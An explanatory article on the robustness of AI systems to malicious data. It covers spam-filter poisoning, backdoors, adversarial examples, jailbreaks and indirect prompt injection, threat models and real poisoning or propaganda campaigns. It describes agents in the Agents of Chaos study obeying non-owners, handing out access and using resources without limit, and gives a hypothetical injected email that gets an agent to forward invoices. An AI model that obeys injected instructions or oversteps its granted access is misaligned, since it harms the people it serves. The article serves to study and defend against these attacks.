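# Robustness of AI systems to malicious training and input data

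## What does robustness to malicious data mean?

Most AI systems in use today, such as spam filters and chatbots, get their behaviour from data rather than from rules written by engineers. Engineers run a procedure that adjusts a model until it fits a large collection of examples, and then they give the model new data to act on. Robustness to malicious data is the degree to which such a system keeps working properly when somebody hostile supplies some of the examples or the new data. The field that studies this is called adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the field by the attacks it studies, which exploit the fact that these systems are statistical and depend on data.

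A data-level attack works only through data that the system learns from or receives. The attacker needs no stolen password and no access to the model's code or weights (the numbers adjusted during training). Sending an email or editing a web page may be enough.

### How a system takes in data

Suppose an office builds a spam filter from ten thousand old emails, each labeled "spam" or "ham" (legitimate mail). During training, an algorithm uses these examples to set the filter's numerical parameters so that its classifications match the labels. The filter then sorts emails that were not in the collection, which are called its test inputs, or simply its inputs. Because spam keeps changing, staff click "report spam" on whatever gets through, and every week the office retrains the filter on the enlarged collection.

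SpamBayes, the open-source filter that Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, chose as their target, works much like this. Its training consists of counting. Each word $w$ gets a raw spam score

$$\text{score}(w)=\frac{s(w)}{s(w)+h(w)}$$

where $s(w)$ is the share of the spam emails in the training set that contain the word, and $h(w)$ is the share of the ham emails that do. A word equally common in both kinds of mail scores 0.5, and a word that occurs only in spam scores 1. For a new email, SpamBayes combines the scores of the most telling words into a verdict of ham, spam or unsure.

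Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are first pretrained to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, much of it from the open internet. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data, such as good answers by human writers, so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. A developer can also turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools that let it take actions, such as browsing, sending email or running code. The office might one day replace its filter with an agent that reads all incoming mail, bins the spam and answers routine questions.

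### Attacks through the training data

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. The office's filter is vulnerable to it because anyone can email the office, and some of those emails end up in next week's training set. Nelson and colleagues call this the contamination assumption.

One imagined attacker is a firm bidding for a contract that wants its competitors' bids to go to the customer's spam folder. It sends the customer junk emails that mention the competitors, and staff report them as spam. Suppose the training set holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham emails, and a competitor's name occurs in ten ham emails and no spam. Its raw score is 0. After staff have reported 100 junk emails containing the name, it occurs in 100 of 5,100 spam emails (1.96%) and 10 of 5,000 ham emails (0.2%), so its score is $1.96/(1.96+0.2)$, or about 0.91. A genuine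 bid now looks like spam, even though every label is correct and no software has malfunctioned. A cruder attack, using emails filled with whole dictionaries of ordinary words, made the SpamBayes filter useless when the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages.

A backdoor is misbehaviour learned in training that appears only when a certain input feature, the trigger, is present. In the office, an attacker who controls a few staff accounts could use them to mark as "not spam" a batch of emails that all contain the same odd reference number. The retrained filter would handle ordinary mail as before, so a check on ordinary mail would find nothing wrong, but junk containing that number would reach the inbox. Vassilev and colleagues note that a backdoor attacker has to act twice, once to plant the trigger and once to present it.

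Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that some researchers also use "poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure itself and gives the victim a finished, corrupted model. Such attacks require far more access than a data-level attacker has, and a result about one kind of poisoning does not necessarily apply to the other.

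### Attacks through the inputs

An attacker can also leave training alone and manipulate the trained model's inputs. An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, to make the model err. Spammers were making them early on. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how statistical filters did well at first, until spammers learned to insert "non-spam" words into their messages and break up telltale words with stray punctuation. In images, the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice.

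If the office uses a language-model agent, the inputs can carry instructions, which makes two more attacks possible. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. An employee jailbreaks the assistant if they keep rephrasing a request for a convincing phishing email as fiction until it writes one. In prompt injection, a language model follows instructions hidden in content it reads, against its user's wishes. If a stranger's email includes an instruction to forward the month's invoices to an outside address and the assistant forwards them, the injection has succeeded. This is indirect prompt injection because the content came from a third party. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak and the victim in an indirect injection, so the two attacks need different protection even when their wording is similar.

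### The threat model

Calling a filter "robust" means little without a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) distinguished attacks by the attacker's aims, and researchers still use their distinctions. An integrity attack gets something bad past the system, such as a spam email that reaches the inbox. An availability attack causes so many errors that people switch the system off. Either kind can target a particular message or be indiscriminate. Vassilev and colleagues add the theft of private information and, for generative models, misuse, which includes jailbreaks.

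In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, while in a black-box attack the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Assuming that the attacker has full knowledge tests the worst case and avoids relying on secrecy, which is weak protection. Barreno and colleagues treat the learning algorithm as public knowledge, following standard security practice. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, considered perfect knowledge an unrealistic assumption, but showed that an attacker can efficiently learn enough about a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each feature, to attack it.

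The result usually depends most on what the attacker can change. In the attacks on SpamBayes, the attacker could write the body of an email but not its headers, and the attacker's messages always entered training as spam. Nelson and colleagues chose these limits to make the attacker weaker, and suggest that an attacker who could also get emails labelled as legitimate would be more dangerous. The model of Dalvi and colleagues penalises the attacker for every alteration, since a spammer gains nothing from disguising an advertisement so much that it no longer sells the product. A threat model also includes the number of attempts the attacker gets. A robustness figure holds for only one threat model, so figures from different threat models can't be compared.

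### The formal definitions

Write $f_\theta$ for a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $(x,y)$ be an input and its correct answer, drawn from the distribution $D$ of ordinary cases. A loss function $\ell$ measures how wrong an answer is. The standard risk is the expected loss:

$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, $R$ is the error rate and $1-R$ is the standard accuracy. For the robust risk, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let an attacker alter each input before the model receives it:

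$$R_{\text{rob}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

The set $S$ contains the allowed changes. For images, it is often every change that shifts no pixel by more than a small amount, and for email it could be every way of adding up to twenty words. With the same 0-or-1 loss, $1-R_{\text{rob}}$ is the robust accuracy. This measure is strict because an email counts as correctly handled only if the filter gets every allowed version of it right. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) notes that the robust risk reduces to the standard risk when $S$ contains only the option of leaving the input unchanged.

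*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) points out that the formula does not account for permitted changes that may alter the correct answer. If twenty added words turn an advertisement into a real enquiry, the filter should change its verdict, but the formula would count that as a failure. So $S$ has to be small enough, or chosen carefully enough, that no permitted change alters the correct answer.

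Measuring the robust risk is harder than defining it, because in general nobody can compute the maximum. Researchers instead run a particular attack and report the damage it does, which gives only a lower bound on the true figure. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, showed how large the gap can be by running a stronger attack on several published defences. One image classifier's accuracy fell from 75% under the original type of attack to 0% under the stronger one.

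For poisoning, the object under attack is the training algorithm $A$, which turns a training set $T$ into a model $A(T)$. The prediction on an input $x$ is robust to $k$ poisoned examples if

$$A(T')(x)=A(T)(x)\quad\text{for every } T' \text{ that differs from } T \text{ in at most } k \text{ examples.}$$

Here $k$ is the poison count, and $k$ as a share of the training set is the poison rate. A proof that the condition holds for a given $x$ and $k$ is a certificate. The condition requires only stability, so a filter that passes every email regardless of its training set would satisfy it. Stability is therefore useful only together with accuracy. Describing a backdoor attack requires both definitions, because the attacker chooses the altered training set $T'$ and later the change $\delta$ that carries the trigger.

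### Noise, drift and adversaries

Engineers have long called a system "robust" if it copes with noise, such as typing errors, blurred scans or poor microphone audio. In the notation above, noise is a $\delta$ drawn at random from some fixed distribution, and robustness is measured by the average loss over those draws. An adversary chooses $\delta$ to make the loss as large as possible, so robustness to malicious data is measured by the maximum loss instead.

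Malicious data also differs from ordinary distribution shift, in which data change for reasons unrelated to the model. Learning theory usually assumes that future data come from the same distribution as the training data, which Barreno and colleagues call stationarity. Real email routinely violates this assumption. December's emails differ from June's, and an office that opens a branch in Lisbon starts to get mail in Portuguese. Retraining a spam filter every week handles much of this change, because neither the season nor the new branch depends on how the filter works. Spammers, however, react to the filter. Dalvi and colleagues observe that methods built for drifting data allow the data to change over time, but not as a function of the classifier. Regular retraining, the standard remedy for drift, also makes one kind of attack easier, because it gives an attacker a new chance each week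 to poison the training data.

Researchers make the same distinction for language models. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classes hallucination, in which a model confidently states falsehoods, as mainly a reliability problem because no active attacker is behind it.

### A failure on one input in a million

Suppose the office's filter errs on one input in a million, and these errors are scattered at random. If the office receives 1,000 emails a day, it can expect one mistake every 1,000 days, or a little under three years. A sensible manager would not pay to reduce that error rate.

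Now suppose a spammer has a copy of the filter to test messages on, and an advertisement with 24 places where a harmless word could be added or left out. That makes $2^{24}$ versions, or about 16.8 million. If the filter misses one in a million, about 17 of them should get through. The chance of finding at least one in $n$ random tries is roughly $1-(1-10^{-6})^n$, which is 63% after a million tries and 95% after three million. At a thousand tries a second, three million take fifty minutes. The spammer then sends a version that got through to everyone, and the filter misses every copy.

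The filter's standard accuracy is 99.9999%. Its robust accuracy is the chance that it catches all 16.8 million versions of a message, which is about $e^{-16.8}$, or one in twenty million.

Treating the errors as independent is crude, because a real model's errors cluster, and some advertisements may have no version that gets past the filter. But clustering also helps attackers, because near misses show them which changes to try next. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries to evade a classifier. A spammer with no copy of the filter and no feedback is much worse off, so an attack success rate is of little use without the number of attempts.

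### Origins

Statisticians began studying the training-data half of the problem in the 1960s. They modelled a sample in which most observations follow the expected bell curve but a small fraction comes from an unknown contaminating distribution, and looked for estimates that stay accurate whatever that distribution is. The mean does badly because a single extreme value can shift it by any amount, while the median hardly moves. The model did not assume an attacker, but an estimate that stays accurate under any contaminating distribution already has a worst-case guarantee.

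Early work on malicious data dealt with spam. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues treated classification as a game in which the filter anticipates the spammer's easiest successful disguise and adjusts for it. In their experiments it greatly outperformed a filter trained in the usual way, though they assumed that each side knew how much effort the other's moves took. Two years later, Barreno and colleagues also considered attackers who corrupt the learning process, and offered some defences that they described as speculative. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and the first against spam filters to 2008. In 2013, two groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, independently found that an attacker can compute adversarial examples by optimisation, using the model's gradients (the directions in which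 small changes to the input alter the output most). Szegedy's group named adversarial examples and showed that they fool deep neural networks, the kind of model used in most of today's AI.

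## Why is robustness to malicious data expected to matter more over time?

In 2015, two years after the groups led by Szegedy and Biggio showed that attackers can compute adversarial examples, AI researchers were already predicting that the security of AI systems would matter more as their use spread. Several authors added to the argument over the following years. It has five premises:

1. AI systems take in more and more data that nobody has vetted.
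2. People give these systems more authority, so a manipulated output does more harm.
3. Attacks get cheaper, partly because AI helps to write them.
4. Systems make fewer ordinary mistakes, so the rare failures that an attacker can provoke make up more of the remaining risk.
5. Many users share a few models, so one successful attack reaches many of them.

A rough formula shows how the premises fit together. Suppose attackers make $A$ attempts a year. Each attempt reaches $n$ systems, works on any one of them with probability $p$, and does harm $h$ wherever it works. The expected harm per year is

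$$H = A \cdot n \cdot p \cdot h$$

Making the systems more robust means lowering $p$. Each percentage point off $p$ prevents harm of $0.01 \cdot A \cdot n \cdot h$, so robustness is worth more whenever $A$, $n$ or $h$ grows, and the increases multiply. If 20 attacks a year ($A$) each reach one office ($n$) and a success costs €500 ($h$), lowering $p$ by one percentage point prevents €100 of harm a year. If all three numbers triple, it prevents €2,700 a year.

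Unvetted data and cheap attacks raise $A$, shared models raise $n$, and authority raises $h$. The premise about ordinary mistakes instead concerns how large $H$ is relative to the harm that the same systems do by accident.

### Origins of the prediction

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) gave an early version of the argument that robustness will matter more over time in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that as AI systems fill more critical roles, "they will take up an increasing proportion of cyber-attack surface area" (the attack surface is the set of places where an attacker can try to get in). They also thought that attackers would probably use AI themselves. They drafted the document with input from people at a 2015 conference, and it became the basis of an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures.

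Russell and colleagues were much less sure about the long run. AI-based attacks might become extremely effective, but AI and more reliable software might also make well-defended systems far less vulnerable than those of 2015. They thought the contest seemed to favour defenders, at least from a cryptographer's point of view, and saw this as a reason to work hard on defence. Their discussion of security covers software bugs and intrusions and does not single out malicious data.

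In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015), Steinhardt, then a PhD student in machine learning, argued that the field lacked the ordinary safety standards of bridge building, although developers wanted to use its products in "increasingly complex and safety-critical situations". In one of his examples, the accuracy of a program for recognising names in text fell from 92% to 58% on a second, superficially similar collection. The cause was distribution shift, not an attack. He separately discussed AI-aided cyberattacks as a possible global catastrophe, and pointed out that access to AI would be harder to restrict than access to nuclear technology because AI needs no particular raw material.

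Malicious data became a central concern in 2021. In the research agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini, Steinhardt and colleagues (2021) connected poisoned web data, shared models and attacks that need few resources, and judged that attackers of machine-learning systems already had a large advantage over defenders.

Hendrycks and colleagues also described a case in which no person is attacking. One neural network scores how desirable an outcome is, and a second AI system tries to get the highest score it can. The second system will tend to find outcomes that the first overrates, much as a spammer finds wordings that a filter misses. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that this kind of weakness causes serious problems for existing proposals to align AI with human aims, which would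 make robustness important even without malicious attackers.

### More unvetted data

By 2021, developers were training models on more and more uncurated data scraped from websites where anyone can post. In their agenda that year, Hendrycks and colleagues warned that a few crafted images, code snippets or sentences on Flickr, GitHub or Twitter could plant a backdoor in a future model. Scraping more data gives attackers more places to post, but a bigger training set also dilutes whatever they add. Whether poisoning gets easier depends on whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of examples.

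The inputs to AI systems have changed more than their training data. A spam filter reads an email and returns a label, while an agent may read the email, its attachment and any web page it links to. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects language models to tools, messaging channels and a persistent memory, and Moltbook, a social network only for AI agents, which had 2.6 million of them registered within weeks. Registrations overstate activity, but an agent that reads such a site takes in text that strangers' software wrote and no editor checked. If an agent stores a malicious message in persistent memory, the message can affect its behavior long after the conversation ends, so the input acts a little like training data.

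Of the five premises this one is probably the hardest to dispute.

### More authority

An AI system's errors can do more harm as people give it more authority. A spam filter may put a message in the wrong folder, but an agent may forward invoices to a stranger, and nobody can take them back. Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind AI systems used in medicine, on roads and in military command centres. Much of the authority people have given AI systems since then is more mundane, and consists of access to accounts, files and command lines.

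In *Agents of Chaos*, researchers gave agents this kind of access on an isolated server, with their own email accounts, persistent storage, system tools and a private chat server. Participants then looked for weaknesses. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners and gave them access they should not have had. Others used computing resources without limit. *Agents of Chaos* attributes the new risk to tools, which can turn a small misunderstanding into an irreversible action. The study reports cases rather than failure rates, so its results cannot be used to estimate how often a typical agent would fail.

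Owners also have more control over authority than over the other factors, because someone has to grant every permission. Whether $h$ keeps growing is therefore partly a choice.

### Cheaper attacks

Hendrycks and colleagues expected hacking to require much less skill if someone could adapt a leading model to the task. They worried that attackers could one day choose from many options that cost almost nothing.

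For ordinary hacking, the evidence from late 2026 fits this well. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges that AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, but unlikely to change their goals. When the review was launched on 3 November, officials had seen a surge in newly discovered software flaws but not yet a matching rise in their exploitation, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. It said attackers were combining automated hacking tools, originally built for authorised security tests, with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing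 ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

Most of these were not data-level attacks. The NCSC was writing about weaknesses in organisations' defences, and none of those it saw attackers exploit were new. The figures therefore support the premise only by analogy. The analogy is fair for text-based attacks, because a model that can write a thousand versions of a phishing email can also write a thousand versions of a prompt injection. For other attacks, the gains from extra effort may be limited. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) varied how many candidate changes its attack tried at each step and found that trying more helped, but with diminishing returns beyond a certain point.

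AI also makes defence easier. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, noted that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, and that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. This is roughly what Russell and colleagues hoped for in 2015. But these gains apply much more to conventional software than to trained models. A programmer can often repair a faulty line of code and leave the rest alone, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues point out that short code patches cannot make a machine-learning system free of errors. If that difference lasts, faster patching could push attackers towards the models by making the software around them harder to break.

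### Fewer ordinary mistakes

Suppose the office's agent handles 100,000 emails a year and makes an ordinary mistake on 1% of them, at an average cost of €10 per mistake. These mistakes cost €10,000 a year, and attacks cost another €5,000, a third of the total. A better model then cuts the ordinary error rate to 0.1%. If attacks work as well as before, ordinary mistakes now cost €1,000 and attacks still cost €5,000, or 83% of the total.

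The office is much better off in this example. The premise is only that attacks make up a growing share of the remaining harm, which is a reason to spend the next euro on robustness rather than on average accuracy. It also assumes that the better model resists attacks no better than the old one did. If the upgrade had also cut successful attacks tenfold, the share would have stayed at a third. Many people in AI safety have assumed that growing capability will bring robustness with it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* instead raises the possibility that worst-case performance will keep lagging behind average performance.

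*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives recent evidence that high averages can hide unreliable behaviour. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and grouped them in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and with four tries they could solve every family. When they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and all the variants, their average fell to 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Among all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do and what it did reliably was as wide as 80 percentage points.

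Nobody in this test searched for the wording or picture that would do the most damage, and mistakes such as miscounting mugs are harmless. Kelly and colleagues also kept only starting questions that at least one of five reference models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the failure rates are higher than on easy questions in general. The result is still relevant because robust accuracy also requires a model to get every version right. The best models would score about 86% against an attacker who could choose among the same variants and tries, and an attacker with a wider choice could only lower that figure.

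Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception. More reasoning time helped the models far less with perception than with text. These results are a little worrying for agents that work by looking at a screen.

### Shared models

A spammer who gets past the office's home-made filter reaches only that office. Suppose that finding a message that works takes €5,000 of work and that each office it reaches yields €50. The attack would lose money against a single office. If a thousand offices use the same model and the message works on 300 of them, it brings in €15,000. Sharing a model therefore raises $A$ as well as $n$, because it makes some attacks worth developing that otherwise would not be.

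Developers increasingly build their products by adapting the same upstream model. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that if that model carries a backdoor, the products may inherit it.

Concentration has advantages for defenders as well. A large provider can afford testing that no small office could, it sees attacks on one customer before they reach the next, and it can repair the model for everyone at once. But sharing a model certainly makes failures coincide. A spammer facing a thousand different filters would have to look for a weakness in each, whereas a weakness found in a shared model exposes every office until the provider fixes it.

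### Attackers often have easier routes

Critics doubt that many attackers will use data-level attacks. Researchers have often justified work on adversarial examples by describing a stop sign altered almost invisibly so that self-driving cars misread it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) responded with a photograph of a knocked-over stop sign. Knocking over a sign takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time, in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow down in storms, so designers of self-driving cars have to handle missing signs anyway.

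Gilmer and colleagues criticised well over fifty papers on defences for assuming an attacker who receives a random input and may alter it only very slightly. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would face these limits, and could not find a compelling one. For example, someone who wants to get past a face-recognition gate with a guard beside it would do better with a good prosthetic mask than with specially patterned glasses, because the mask fools the guard too.

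Four years later, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, including researchers from Meta and Norton, took the point further in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), which set out to close the gap between research on adversarial machine learning and practice. "Abundant real-world evidence", they wrote, suggests that actual attackers use simple tactics. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same objection to systems that watch computer networks for intruders. Outsiders cannot see the gradients of such a model and usually cannot query it, and there is no concrete evidence that a real intruder has ever used gradients to evade one. Defences against gradient attacks also take substantial resources and bring little benefit in this setting. The NCSC's reports are consistent with this, since attackers with capable AI are still mostly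 using it on familiar weaknesses.

This seems right as a criticism of a research programme, and people who expect robustness to matter more have largely accepted it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that malware only has to get past the detector to count as a successful attack, whether or not it resembles harmless software.

But the simple tactics are often data-level attacks themselves. Gilmer and colleagues describe pirates who stream a pay-per-view boxing match and evade the copyright detector by cropping the picture or filming a television screen. Viewers can see the changes but don't mind. The study of network intrusion likewise considers the most practical attacks to be changes to the traffic made without any knowledge of the model. An attacker can also search for weaknesses without gradients, by making random changes and keeping the ones that help. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production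 Malware Detection System* raises this possibility in reply to the objection, but it assumes without demonstrating that such a search would proceed much like its own gradient-based attack.

Language models further weaken the objection that attackers have easier options than manipulating data, because with these models manipulating data is often the easy option. Altering a stop sign invisibly takes far more skill than pushing it over, but anyone who can write an email can put an instruction in it. If an agent reads an office's mail, few other ways to break into the office are as easy.

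### Restricting access may be cheaper

Another objection is that the attacks will come, but robustness is the wrong thing to work on. An agent that has no permission to send email outside the office cannot forward the invoices to a stranger, even if an injection has fooled it. In the formula, this restriction lowers $h$ without changing $p$, and it may need only a change of settings. Designers of self-driving cars do something similar when they build a control system that stays safe even if the sign detector fails.

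Asking users for permission also creates work for them, and someone who approves hundreds of actions a week is not much of a safeguard. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 papers and open-source systems on user permissions for agents and compares five commercial agents. The commercial agents often make users choose between approving actions one by one and letting a language model decide, with little insight into how it does so. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle these decisions, cites a similar complaint that users are caught between approval fatigue and uncontrolled autonomy.

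Using a language model to decide which permissions to grant an agent brings back the original problem. If the model reads the same email as the agent, an attacker can write that email to target both. Michael and Roesner find that researchers and companies share an interest in deterministic enforcement, in which fixed rules block an action regardless of what any model outputs. These rules don't depend on a model's robustness, but someone has to write them in advance for tasks that people gave to an agent because the details were hard to foresee.

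Some tasks also need the dangerous combination of permissions. An agent that answers customers' questions from the office's files has to read messages from strangers, look things up and send replies. The office can limit which files the agent can read and allow it to reply only to the sender. Both limits help, but the sender may be the attacker, and then only the model's judgement can prevent it from leaking sensitive information from the files it can read.

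## Have attackers used malicious data outside research?

Attackers have used malicious data outside research. More than twenty years ago, spammers were disguising messages to get past filters already in use. More recently, many people have tried to corrupt language models and agents, and some have got false claims into chatbots' answers. But in the best-known cases, no one has shown that outsiders deliberately corrupted the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time).

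### Search results and trained weights

News reports tend to call all such attacks "poisoning". *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post on security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog, describes a journalist's experiment. The journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page about the best technology reporters at eating hot dogs. The page cited a championship that doesn't exist and ranked the journalist first. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating its claims.

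The false page probably reached the answer through web search, although the post's title attributes the answer to training data. The claim appeared too quickly for training, which takes far longer than a day for a large model. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question and add the pages they find to the model's input. If that happened here, the model's weights didn't change, and the claim should disappear once the author deletes the page or the developer blocks the site.

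A falsehood in the weights would remain after both steps, and removing it might require retraining the model. A researcher has to test the model with search switched off to prove that the falsehood is in the weights. Proving that particular data put it there ideally also requires comparing copies of the model trained with and without that data. Outsiders can rarely run either test on a commercial model. Malicious web pages therefore prove only that someone attempted an attack. If a model gives a false answer that links to one of those pages, this proves only that the page affected the model's search.

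### Tay and Gmail

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from its conversations, on Twitter in March 2016. Users sent it abusive messages, Tay posted racist ones, and Microsoft took it offline within a day, blaming a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. It is less clear whether Tay learned to write these posts from users. Tay would also repeat a user's words on request, which involves no learning and accounts for some of its worst posts. This makes Tay a weak example of data poisoning, although people often cite it as one.

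Gmail's spam filter, which learns partly from users' reports, is a less famous but more convincing case. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote that advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead the filter. Google had seen at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Google could observe the false reports directly, so this is good evidence that the attempts took place, but it doesn't show how much extra spam reached users' inboxes.

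### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison data openly. Nightshade, a tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, lets artists alter their pictures in ways that people barely notice. An image generator trained on the altered pictures learns wrong associations, such as linking the word "dog" to pictures of cats. The researchers wanted to make it expensive for companies to train on art without permission. They demonstrated the effect on models in their own experiments, but only the companies could say whether artists' uploads have damaged a commercial product.

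The people behind Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026, want to do something similar on a huge scale. They ask website owners to hide links in their pages that lead the crawlers collecting training data to a practically endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs. They write on the project's website that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) repeats a claim, from a single source who spoke to the news site The Register, that the members work for major US AI companies. The headline goes well beyond the evidence, and the article itself leaves open how many sites will take part and whether AI companies will simply filter the bad code out.

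The Reddit group r/poison got a false story into a search engine's AI summary. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026), the group had 46,000 followers by August, seven months after it began. Its members post invented news in the chatty style that AI companies value as training data. In one story, Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026 after the vice president bit him. For a while, people who asked the search engine DuckDuckGo whether Trump was dead got an AI summary stating that he had died of rabies.

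DuckDuckGo's summary appears to be right again, and the quick recovery suggests that the false posts came in through search. The evidence is one trade-press article about one answer, which doesn't show broad damage to the model. Reddit took no action because it considers the group "clearly satire". A media researcher quoted by AdNews said brands use much the same methods, which they call optimisation, to get themselves into AI answers.

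### The Pravda network

Researchers disagree most about Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims a third of the time.

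The evidence that the network's operators intend to shape chatbots' answers is circumstantial. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, calls this intent almost certain and describes how the sites give crawlers a directory of their pages. But ordinary websites also publish such directories to help search engines.

The effect is also disputed. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) criticises NewsGuard for not releasing its full list of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. The paper's own test put 13 questions to four chatbots several times, from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers cited a Pravda site to support the false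 claim.

Nearly all 34 citations came in reply to very specific questions that reputable outlets had not covered. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* concludes that the problem is these gaps, known as data voids, rather than manipulation. That seems too strong, because somebody who wanted to manipulate chatbots would do best to publish on subjects that nobody else covers. The citations therefore fit both explanations. The study also acknowledges that people can create data voids artificially.

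Later audits produced wildly different figures, largely because they asked different questions:

- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models on topics picked for their lack of mainstream coverage. Both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers.
- The think tank Demos tested five models on claims by a Russian front organisation. About one in six of 3,000 answers supported or amplified them, and 52% explicitly refuted them, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026).
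- Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, report on 6,000 questions generated from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, and nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Fewer than 10% of answers agreed with Kremlin narratives even when the questions came from propaganda, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions.

The wording of the question also matters. According to The Insider, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found that chatbots cited sources linked to the Russian state in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to overtly manipulative ones. A chatbot is thus fairly unlikely to return propaganda when asked a normal question about the war, and much more likely to when asked about an obscure rumour.

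The language of the question can matter even more. For *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, against 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Only 1% of those citations went to the covert Pravda network, and most went to openly run Russian state media and institutions. The rate did not rise as the election approached, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute these citations mainly to how the assistants pick sources.

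### Propaganda in the weights

All of these audits looked at finished answers, which mix what a model retrieved with what it had learned in training. DFRLab tried to isolate what was learned by testing Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without a chatbot's extra training. The researchers gave the model the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it would produce the rest.

In a test by DFRLab, a large language model completed an article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training, had stored that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model had therefore memorized a propaganda article, but this does not show that it would repeat the article's claims when asked about the subject. Common Crawl also held nearly 10,000 pages from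 another Russian propaganda operation, and DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them.

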